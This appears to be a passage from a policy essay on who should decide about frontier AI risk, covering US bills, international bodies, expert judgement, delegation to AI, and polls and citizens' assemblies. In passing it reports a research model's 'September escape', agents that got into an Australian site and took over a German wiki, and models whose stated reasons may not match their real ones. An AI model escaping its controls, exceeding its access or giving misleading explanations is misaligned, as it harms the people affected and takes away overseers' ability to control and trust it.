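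Governments have weaknesses as deciders too. Their officials know less than the companies' engineers and may have to rely on those engineers to explain the tests. Officials also have distorted incentives. A regulator who approves a system that kills people can expect a public inquiry, but nobody can name the patients who died because an approval took two years longer. In the invented case, the regulator might therefore give less weight to 62 million deaths during a delay than to a much smaller number of expected deaths from a release. Military rivalry creates the opposite incentive, since a government that fears falling behind an enemy may approve a system it would otherwise have refused.

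### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ over who does the testing and what a developer has to show.

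| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | A licensing system, with approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
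| When testing or approval applies | Under the regulator's evaluation system | Before release | Before use inside the company as well as before release |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the Commerce Secretary block a release, and it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, limit how fast a company's models may improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models harm third parties through actions the developers did not intend. Testing before internal use matters because the September escape involved a research model that no customer had ever used.

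Having government staff do the testing removes one conflict of interest. A private auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company it audits, as credit-rating agencies did with the banks whose bonds they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. Independent organisations may pay more and find skilled testers more easily, so using government staff means giving up some expertise in return for better incentives.

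Under all of the proposals, somebody still has to judge how much risk is acceptable. A Commerce Secretary who can block unacceptably dangerous models, for example, would have to decide whether to block one that might halve ordinary deaths but has a 2% chance of killing everyone. The less Congress specifies in the law, the more that decision depends on who the Secretary is.

States would also keep some of this power, because none of the three proposals overrides stronger state laws. The Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among its cosponsors, to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Differing state rules cost companies more, but they also prevent a weak federal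 regulator from lowering the standard everywhere.

The main practical problem is that legislation is slow. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months, which means July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Amodei warned in his September essay that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

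In his November essay, Amodei calls for a law that includes not only risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, but also speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement and some control over the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. OpenAI also says it supports government action on pacing. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it promised concrete proposals later and urged governments to adopt agreed safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn. That approach suits a fast-moving technology, provided the early safeguards don't become an excuse for dropping the later ones.

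### The White House and the danger of state power

President Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Supporters of this position fear that strict rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones.

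The administration has been less hands-off than that remark suggests. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as in effect a formal version of what the administration already does. The White House's AI task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. So the practical dispute is partly over whether Congress should write the rules into law. A statute would make it easier for a company to learn the standard for approval and challenge a refusal in court. When approval depends on the goodwill of the White House, a rival with better political connections might get its model approved sooner.

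In his June proposal, Amodei calls for protection against such favouritism and for broader limits on state power. A government with very capable AI could analyse the data that companies already sell and infer the most private details of every citizen's life. It could also use automated weapons to carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. Among other safeguards, Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement and guarantee that anyone facing legal action by the government has access to AI at least as capable as the AI used against them. He argues that AI may soon be so powerful that neither companies nor governments can safely be trusted with it alone.

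This worry applies more to governments that own or control AGI than to governments that can forbid its release. An aviation regulator can ground an aeroplane without having the right to fly it. Congress could similarly let an agency block a model but not use it. It could also let courts review the agency's decisions and require the armed forces to meet the same tests as companies, because a military exemption would leave the most dangerous uses with the least supervision.

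Anthropic has also tried to divide power inside the company, through a Long-Term Benefit Trust meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust may restrain the owners, but people outside the company can't elect or remove its trustees.

### The case for international decisions

An American regulator answers to Americans, but the companies it oversees may harm people elsewhere. This has already happened on a small scale. Agents from a California company got into an Australian statistics site and took over a German wiki, and Australian and German voters cannot remove the officials who supervise that company.

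Countries also face the same dilemma as competing companies, and a national law can't bind a foreign rival. Only an agreement between countries can.

The United Nations has two bodies that deal with AI, and neither can stop a developer from building a system. In August 2025 a General Assembly resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members don't represent their governments. They assess the evidence each year and are supposed to avoid prescribing policy. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the findings, and scheduled its first sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies cover only non-military uses. The panel can inform governments, which matters most for countries with no AI laboratories of their own.

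Jerome Glenn and others want to create a UN agency for AGI, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under nuclear safeguards, a country declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors measure it to check that none is missing. If the figures don't match, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. An AI agency could similarly count advanced chips and inspect large data centres. It would have more trouble tracking the models themselves, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

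The nuclear example also shows how slow and limited such bodies can be. The IAEA opened in 1957, 12 years after the first atomic bombs, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions, and those members include the US and China, the two leading AI powers.

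Influence would be unequal under any voting rule. The less populous half of the UN's members have half the votes in the General Assembly but less than 5% of the world's people. If votes were allocated by population, India and China together would have more than a third of them. If they were allocated by money or computing power, the countries that build AGI would decide for those that only face its risks. An international body can still be more accountable to the people of Bolivia than a foreign company is, even if Bolivia has only a small share of the votes.

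Amodei's June essay suggests starting with a coalition of democracies. Its members would share chips and deny them to adversaries, adopt compatible safety rules, and share the benefits of AI, so that other countries would want to join. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* replies that risks on the scale Amodei describes cross the coalition's borders. It proposes a General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI, with a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber dangers. A body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

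A coalition that included the US could act sooner, because it would control much of the chip supply and most of the leading companies. But denying China chips might make it less willing to accept limits on its own AI. The UN body would represent more of the people at risk, but it couldn't restrict anything in the US or China without their agreement.

Rivals can agree on narrower matters where an accident would hurt both. Amodei's November essay welcomes American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the September essay suggests a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as an early agreement. A hotline requires little trust in the other side's intentions, while a limit on training would require each side to believe that the other had no hidden data centre.

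### What experts can and can't settle

Companies, governments and the UN all depend on experts. As with the atomic bomb, experts can estimate the risks of AGI but have no special knowledge of whether they are worth taking, so a vote among engineers on that question would reflect the engineers' own values.

The distinction is harder to keep in practice, because a scientist who declares something "safe" has already judged which mistakes are worse, as the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953. Suppose that wrongly calling a system safe would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly calling it dangerous. An expert minimising expected harm should call it safe only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. If the first mistake is only ten times as bad, the limit rises to 1 in 11, or about 9%. Two experts who agree that the chance is 5% could therefore give opposite verdicts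 because they weigh the mistakes differently.

Experts can avoid much of this problem by reporting the 5% and how unsure they are of it, and leaving the verdict to a body with the authority to choose. Under the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence's condition of "broad scientific consensus", experts would have to give the verdict themselves, which would include part of the choice about values. Even an estimate alone involves some judgement, since somebody has to decide which harms to study.

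It also matters who employs the experts. Company researchers know the systems best, but a serious danger they find may threaten the value of their own shares. Coxon and Hubinger's public warnings show that some will speak out anyway. An official body could draw on company researchers' knowledge more safely if it also heard from specialists whose income doesn't depend on AI companies.

### Delegating decisions to AI

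If AI systems come to understand these risks better than any human expert, people may want to let them decide. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares this with a problem that legislatures already face. Congress creates agencies that know more than it does about medicines or air pollution, but an agency may drift from the purpose Congress gave it. Administrative law, which governs these agencies, lets Congress use their knowledge while keeping some control.

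Caputo draws several rules for AI from American administrative law. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates a major question. People who delegate to an AI system should likewise set its goal and keep the most important choices for themselves, such as the military use of autonomous AI. Courts that can't judge an agency's science can still check whether it considered the evidence and gave its real reasons. Agencies must also invite public comments on proposed rules, and Caputo would require AI systems to consider human comments and answer them.

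Setting risk thresholds is one example of how people and AI systems might divide the work. Under clear instructions, an AI system could study a company's models and the criminals who might misuse them, and propose the level at which extra safeguards should apply. An accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. But if that person had to review 200 proposals in an eight-hour day, they would have less than two and a half minutes for each, and the AI system would in effect be deciding.

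Caputo acknowledges that the comparison with agencies has limits. An agency contains thousands of people, some of whom will resign or talk to a journalist if it breaks the law, whereas many copies of one AI model may share the same fault. Caputo thinks tools for inspecting a model's internal workings could eventually reveal its reasons better than anyone can discover an official's. Until they do, a model might give a convincing explanation that has little to do with why it reached its answer.

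Delegating much more than this became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026. On 25 November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would eventually hand decision-making authority to superintelligent AI, and in some circumstances should. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both said people should stay in charge. Hashim and colleagues note that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

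Anthropic denied this was its position and said Amodei had consistently argued for human control, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* (2026). Amodei said it was "absurd" to surrender such powers and called government by AI a "terrible idea" for the same reasons that autocracy is. He distinguished government by AI from automating particular tasks, such as driving or designing medicines. Axios stood by its report, according to Newsweek. The two accounts could both be true, since employees can hold a view their company rejects.

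Amodei's distinction is clear for a self-driving car but less clear for an AI system that writes safety rules or decides which patients get a scarce drug first. Those are also particular tasks, but they involve the kind of choice that governments make. A more useful question may be whether people could take the task back from the AI. A city that lets AI control its traffic lights can switch to another system next year, but if a government had let AI run its army, courts and power stations for a decade, there might be nobody left who knew how to do the work.

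The best argument for giving AI more power is that bad human decisions also kill people. If an AI system judged risks far better than any government, refusing to follow it would lead to deaths. But Estlund's reply to experts, that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule, applies to AI too. An electorate could choose to follow the system's advice on most matters, as patients usually follow their doctors' advice, and stop if the results were bad. A permanent transfer of power would take that choice away from everyone born later, including people who had good evidence that the system was wrong.

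## Polls, votes and citizens' assemblies

The people AGI might kill have a claim to some say in decisions about it. The public can take part in three ways, which give people very different amounts of power. They can state their preferences, usually in a poll, which governments are free to ignore. They can inform a decision, as when a group of citizens studies a question and sends recommendations to a legislature. Or they can make the decision themselves in a binding referendum.

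Company leaders already make assumptions about what the public should put up with. Sam Altman said in autumn 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice and that the vast majority of people would refuse the trade. Polls can partly test whether most people would refuse it.

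### What people say about the pace of AI

In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compares five national polls. A majority in each said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster and dates, 2026 | Sample | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
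| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 55% slow down or stop |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should AI companies stop or slow down until their systems' safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% slow down or stop |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
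| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

CBS and Quinnipiac asked similar questions about a week apart, but their results differed by 22 points. Sampling error explains only a few of those points. Much of the rest probably comes from the words "until their safety can be evaluated", which gave Quinnipiac's respondents a reason for a slowdown and a point at which it would end. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop altogether, compared with 12% in CBS's.

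Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls that published results by party. In three of them, most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast, but in the CBS poll only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop.

Evidence from other countries is older or less detailed. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and that richer people and men were more optimistic than others. Respondents also ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

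Many poll respondents know little about what their governments are doing on AI. The Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026* found that only 9% of 2,010 Australians surveyed in 2026 had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. Their answers are weak evidence about which agency should have which powers, though people can reasonably want safer AI without knowing an agency's name. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) similarly thinks polls indicate only broadly how the public would judge particular proposals.

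The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "strong public buy-in" before anyone develops superintelligence. These five polls suggest that developers don't have it in the US, though none included a question about what people would give up by waiting.

### What chance of catastrophe people would accept

In the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, half of the 933 Australians questioned would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*).

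Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 40 years left should accept a risk of immediate death of up to 33% to gain another 20 years. At a 1% risk, that person's remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 59.4. Half the respondents turned down roughly this offer. They may care about humanity's survival as well as their own, doubt that AI would deliver the benefits, or refuse to trade lives in this way. Häggström claims that most people would reject a 1,000-year life at a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. The result partly supports him, but only half the respondents refused, and they were offered far fewer extra years.

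The Australians were even stricter when asked about safety standards. About 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. If everyone who didn't reject the 1% risk would have accepted it, at least 44% of the sample both expected aviation-grade safety and would have accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe. People may judge a risk quite differently when a question mentions a large benefit, so a poll about safety alone can't show how much risk they would accept in exchange for that benefit.

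Noetel also reports that 80% would support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that even a 50-year delay had majority support. The 10-year delay lowers the risk by 0.45 percentage points a year, just above the 0.39 points that made waiting worthwhile in the invented case where a release would halve ordinary deaths. A 50-year delay with the same total reduction would lower the risk by only 0.09 points a year. Someone who supports that delay might be thinking of future generations, or might not have considered the patients who would die in the meantime.

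A better question would include both the benefit and the harm of delay. For example, it could describe a two-year delay that would lower the risk of extinction from 4% to 2%, but during which 62 million people whom AI could have saved would die.

### How wording and argument move the answers

Two American polls from early 2023 show how much wording can matter. Monmouth University found that 9% of people expected AI to do more good than harm. About three months later, the research group Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities also let people choose from more levels of good and harm.

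Poll answers also depend on the time limit in the question. In a YouGov poll that set no limit, 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. When Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods, 9% thought this at least moderately likely in the next 10 years, and 22% in the next 50 years.

People can also believe a danger is real without being moved to act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group tested. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have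 experienced.

The test measured how well particular messages worked, so a better-written message about extinction might have done better. The results still suggest that public pressure on AI companies will mostly concern jobs and children, even if extinction is the larger danger. Rules that protect children from chatbots wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk from AGI.

A longer argument can change people's minds, at least in the short term. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance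 that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much people had heard about AI risk | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

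The newcomers' answers shifted most, and the experts' shifted slightly in the opposite direction, though only two of the ten experts changed their answer. People also became more confident in their estimates after an hour of discussion.

This audience was far from typical, since its members had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate beforehand was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. About half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, and some of them may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. No comparison group heard an equally able speaker argue that AI is safe. The experiment shows that newcomers' views can shift quickly, but not that the shift made them more accurate.

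### What a vote can say about AGI

Unlike a poll, a vote can bind a government. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

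These votes settle what a developer may build in a particular town. They reveal much less about what voters think of AGI, because someone who fears extinction and someone who fears a higher electricity bill cast the same vote. A supporter of AGI might also vote against a data centre next door and be glad to see it built in another state. Developers could build elsewhere, so the measures may raise the cost of AI without giving anyone control over its safety.

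The midterm elections on the same day gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, data centres and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also says strong AI legislation has become much more likely.

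A general election combines many issues in one choice, so a party can win even if most voters disagree with it about AI. Suppose 60 of 100 voters want AI to slow down, and one of two parties promises to slow it. If 25 of those 60 vote for the other party because of taxes, and 10 of the remaining 40 vote for the slowdown party for unrelated reasons, the slowdown party loses 45 to 55. Such a result is quite likely for an issue that people rank below unemployment and war.

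A referendum on AGI would avoid the problem by asking a single question, but that question would have to be simple. A yes-or-no vote on "slowing down AI" would not settle how much to slow it, until when, or what to give up in return. The US Constitution does not provide for national referendums, and voters in one country could not bind developers in another.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. Suppose a government wants an assembly of 100 people to consider how much risk from AGI is acceptable. Its organisers might write to 10,000 randomly chosen households and hear back from 500 people willing to take part. They would then draw 100 names so that the group matched the population in age, sex, region and education.

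Members of a citizens' assembly would meet over several weekends, with pay and help with childcare so that people with jobs and families could attend. They would hear from experts and campaigners who disagree, question them, and discuss the evidence in small groups with trained facilitators. At the end they would vote on recommendations, and the government would reply.

Random invitations make an assembly more representative than the audience at Soares's talk, but they don't remove self-selection. In this example 95% of the households never replied, and people who care about AI would be more likely to volunteer. The organisers could also ask volunteers whether AI is moving too fast and choose members whose answers, as a group, match national polls. Even a perfectly random group of 100 could differ from the population by about 10 percentage points on an evenly divided question. An assembly's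 main advantage over a poll is that its members have time to hear opposing arguments.

Ireland and France show how much the effect of a citizens' assembly depends on what the government does next. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. In France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, 150 people spent nine months developing proposals to cut emissions. President Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he rejected some and the government weakened others.

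### Exercises on AI

AI companies have run several large consultations. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised OpenAI on one of them, describes the results in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026).

| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Supplied principles for a chatbot | Anthropic trained a test model on them |
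| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | 10 teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Built ways to collect public views on AI | Prototypes |
| Meta's forum on virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Discussed harassment in small online groups | A measure of opinion |
| Meta's two forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | Discussed chatbots' openness, cultural sensitivity and data retention | A measure of opinion |
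| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Told an AI interviewer how they use AI and what they hope for from it | A survey of users |

The first of these, Collective Constitutional AI, went furthest towards changing a product. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, and Anthropic turned the most widely supported ones into a "constitution" for training. The resulting model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. But Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from Claude and a few outside experts but not from the public. She is also disappointed that OpenAI's programme never came close to the scale the company's reach could support.

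The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to guide technology, runs the Global Dialogues. In each round, about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI and rate one another's written answers. The dialogues show how views differ between countries. They are closer to detailed polls than to assemblies, because participants don't first spend days studying evidence together.

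Most of these exercises concerned how chatbots should behave or how people use them, not whether anyone should build AGI or how much risk is acceptable.

Exercises run by governments have had clearer effects. In *Who controls AI?* (Tang, 2026), Audrey Tang is asked how to change people's feeling that AI is something done to them, and begins with the assembly on deepfake scam advertisements that Taiwan held in 2024, when Tang was digital minister. The government texted 200,000 random numbers, and 447 people, selected to match the population, met online in small groups. They wanted platforms to verify advertisers and share liability for losses from fraudulent ads, and within months the legislature passed a law with similar rules. Unlike AGI, the problem was narrow and familiar, and the government could make the companies involved obey.

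Canada has held citizens' assemblies on online expression. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, the assemblies' recommendations included a digital services regulator, an ombudsperson and more transparency about decisions made by algorithms.

Nobody has yet held a global assembly with power over AI. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent global assembly that was then being set up, with climate change as its first subject. Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make global deliberation part of international AI governance, and in July 2026 it sent recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes a cheaper option, in which partners in many countries hold local discussions under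 a common framework and combine the findings.

### Landemore and Tang's proposal

In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, Landemore and Tang (2026) proposed in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a global citizens' assembly set the pace of frontier AI development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

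Landemore and Tang describe a race between AI companies inside a race between countries. American companies say they can't slow down because China would win, so ending the race between countries would remove their best excuse. Landemore and Tang argue that both races look more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. In the stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag and goes after the hare only if he expects the others to leave.

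In the earlier example of two AI companies, racing alone was worth $18 billion to a company and slowing down together was worth $13 billion, so both raced. Suppose racing alone is so dangerous, even for the winner, that it is worth only $11 billion. The table shows what each choice is now worth to the first company.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First company slows down | $13 billion | $6 billion |
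| First company races | $11 billion | $10 billion |

The first company should now do whatever it expects its rival to do. If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is the better choice when

13p + 6(1 − p) > 11p + 10(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above two thirds. Trust is harder to sustain in a larger group. If there were four rivals and any one of them could spoil the slowdown, a 90% chance of each holding back would not be quite enough, because the chance that all four did so would be only 66%.

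Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies racing to build AGI need assurance more than coercion. If inspectors could catch a racing rival early, a company that slowed down would be left with $9 billion instead of $6 billion. It would then be willing to slow down if the chance of its rival doing so was above one third.

They argue that assurance requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could provide some of the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds the evaluators apply, so a rival company, let alone a rival government, has little reason to trust their findings. An assembly drawn from the whole world could be a more credible witness because it would have no lead of its own to protect.

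The argument works only if the racers think racing is very dangerous for themselves. Suppose racing alone is worth $18 billion to a company if nothing goes wrong, and nothing if there is a disaster. Racing alone is then worth less than the $13 billion from a joint slowdown only if the chance of disaster is above 28%. An executive who puts it at 5% and counts only the company's money is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and no assurance will make him slow down. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Hendrix quotes, suggests that the US government may see the race that way too. Getting players like these to slow down takes penalties as well as trust, or evidence that changes their estimate of the danger.

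### Competence and speed

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. It argues that they are badly suited to finding out why an AI system escaped its controls, because that takes specialists and may involve information too dangerous to share widely. This division of work is the paper's answer to the objection that people chosen by lot don't understand AI.

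Specialists can estimate a risk and leave citizens to decide whether to accept it, but the two tasks are hard to separate when experts disagree. An assembly that heard the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% might approve a release that it would refuse after hearing an expert who said 12%. One solution is to ask members to decide in advance what to do at a risk of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and how sure they would want to be that the true figure was no higher. Specialists could then supply the estimate.

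Assemblies are also slow. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, less time than it would take to send invitations and process the replies. An assembly could still set rules for emergencies in advance, such as which incidents require a pause and who must approve a restart. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* treats some slowness as an advantage because it gives people time to reach a decision others can accept.

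Landemore proposes a plan in three stages. First, AI chatbots would ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do, and would produce a draft global constitution within months. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion users, so the means of asking already exist. People would then discuss and correct the draft in live online groups. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would feed into a global assembly that could ratify or replace the text. If time ran out before the later stages were complete, the draft would still be available.

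### Capture

An assembly's organisers can influence its conclusions by choosing the question, speakers and written material. At the Harvard event, people who knew little about AI risk raised their estimates by an average of 12 points after about an hour. An assembly would consist mostly of such people, which suggests these choices could matter a lot. Organisers could let opposing sides choose equal numbers of speakers, or run several assemblies at once with different speakers and check whether they reached the same conclusions.

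Landemore's first stage is especially vulnerable to company influence, because the companies whose conduct is in question would own the systems that collect and summarise the public's views. She acknowledges this and cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average person's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society. She suggests having several models debate one another to create a record of their disagreements, but a handful of companies would still control all of them.

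Governments could also put pressure on members. If a global assembly of 1,000 people matched the world's population, about 170 would come from China, 40 from the US and one or two from Bolivia. Members from authoritarian countries might be afraid to contradict their government in public. Secret ballots would help, but a government might still suspect that a rival had coached or threatened the members from its country, and then it wouldn't trust the assembly's findings.

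### Power over governments

Even a fair and well-informed assembly can't inspect a data centre or switch one off. Landemore compares a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She expects countries that refuse to take part to face consequences, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from favourable access to chips. That threat would work on countries that need foreign chips, but much less on the US, whose companies design most of the best ones.

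She wants the UN to convene the final assembly, but the leading powers do not treat the UN as the only forum. Over about six weeks in summer 2026, G7 leaders met AI executives in France, all 193 UN members met in Geneva, and China prepared a conference in Shanghai while building support for a separate AI organisation, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

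One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes a more radical plan. It would give the public governing shares in powerful AI companies and power over their rules and profits, and a Global AI Assembly would be its international body. With enough votes, the public could stop a company from inside. But governments would first have to buy or seize the shares, which needs more political support than the regulation now before Congress.

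An assembly could gain real influence sooner if a government that already has power over developers agreed to be bound by part of the assembly's advice. The bills in Congress would leave officials considerable discretion over how much risk is too much. Congress could require the regulator to put that question to a national assembly and either adopt the answer or publicly explain why not. The assembly would represent only Americans, but it would advise an agency that could stop some of the companies most likely to build AGI.
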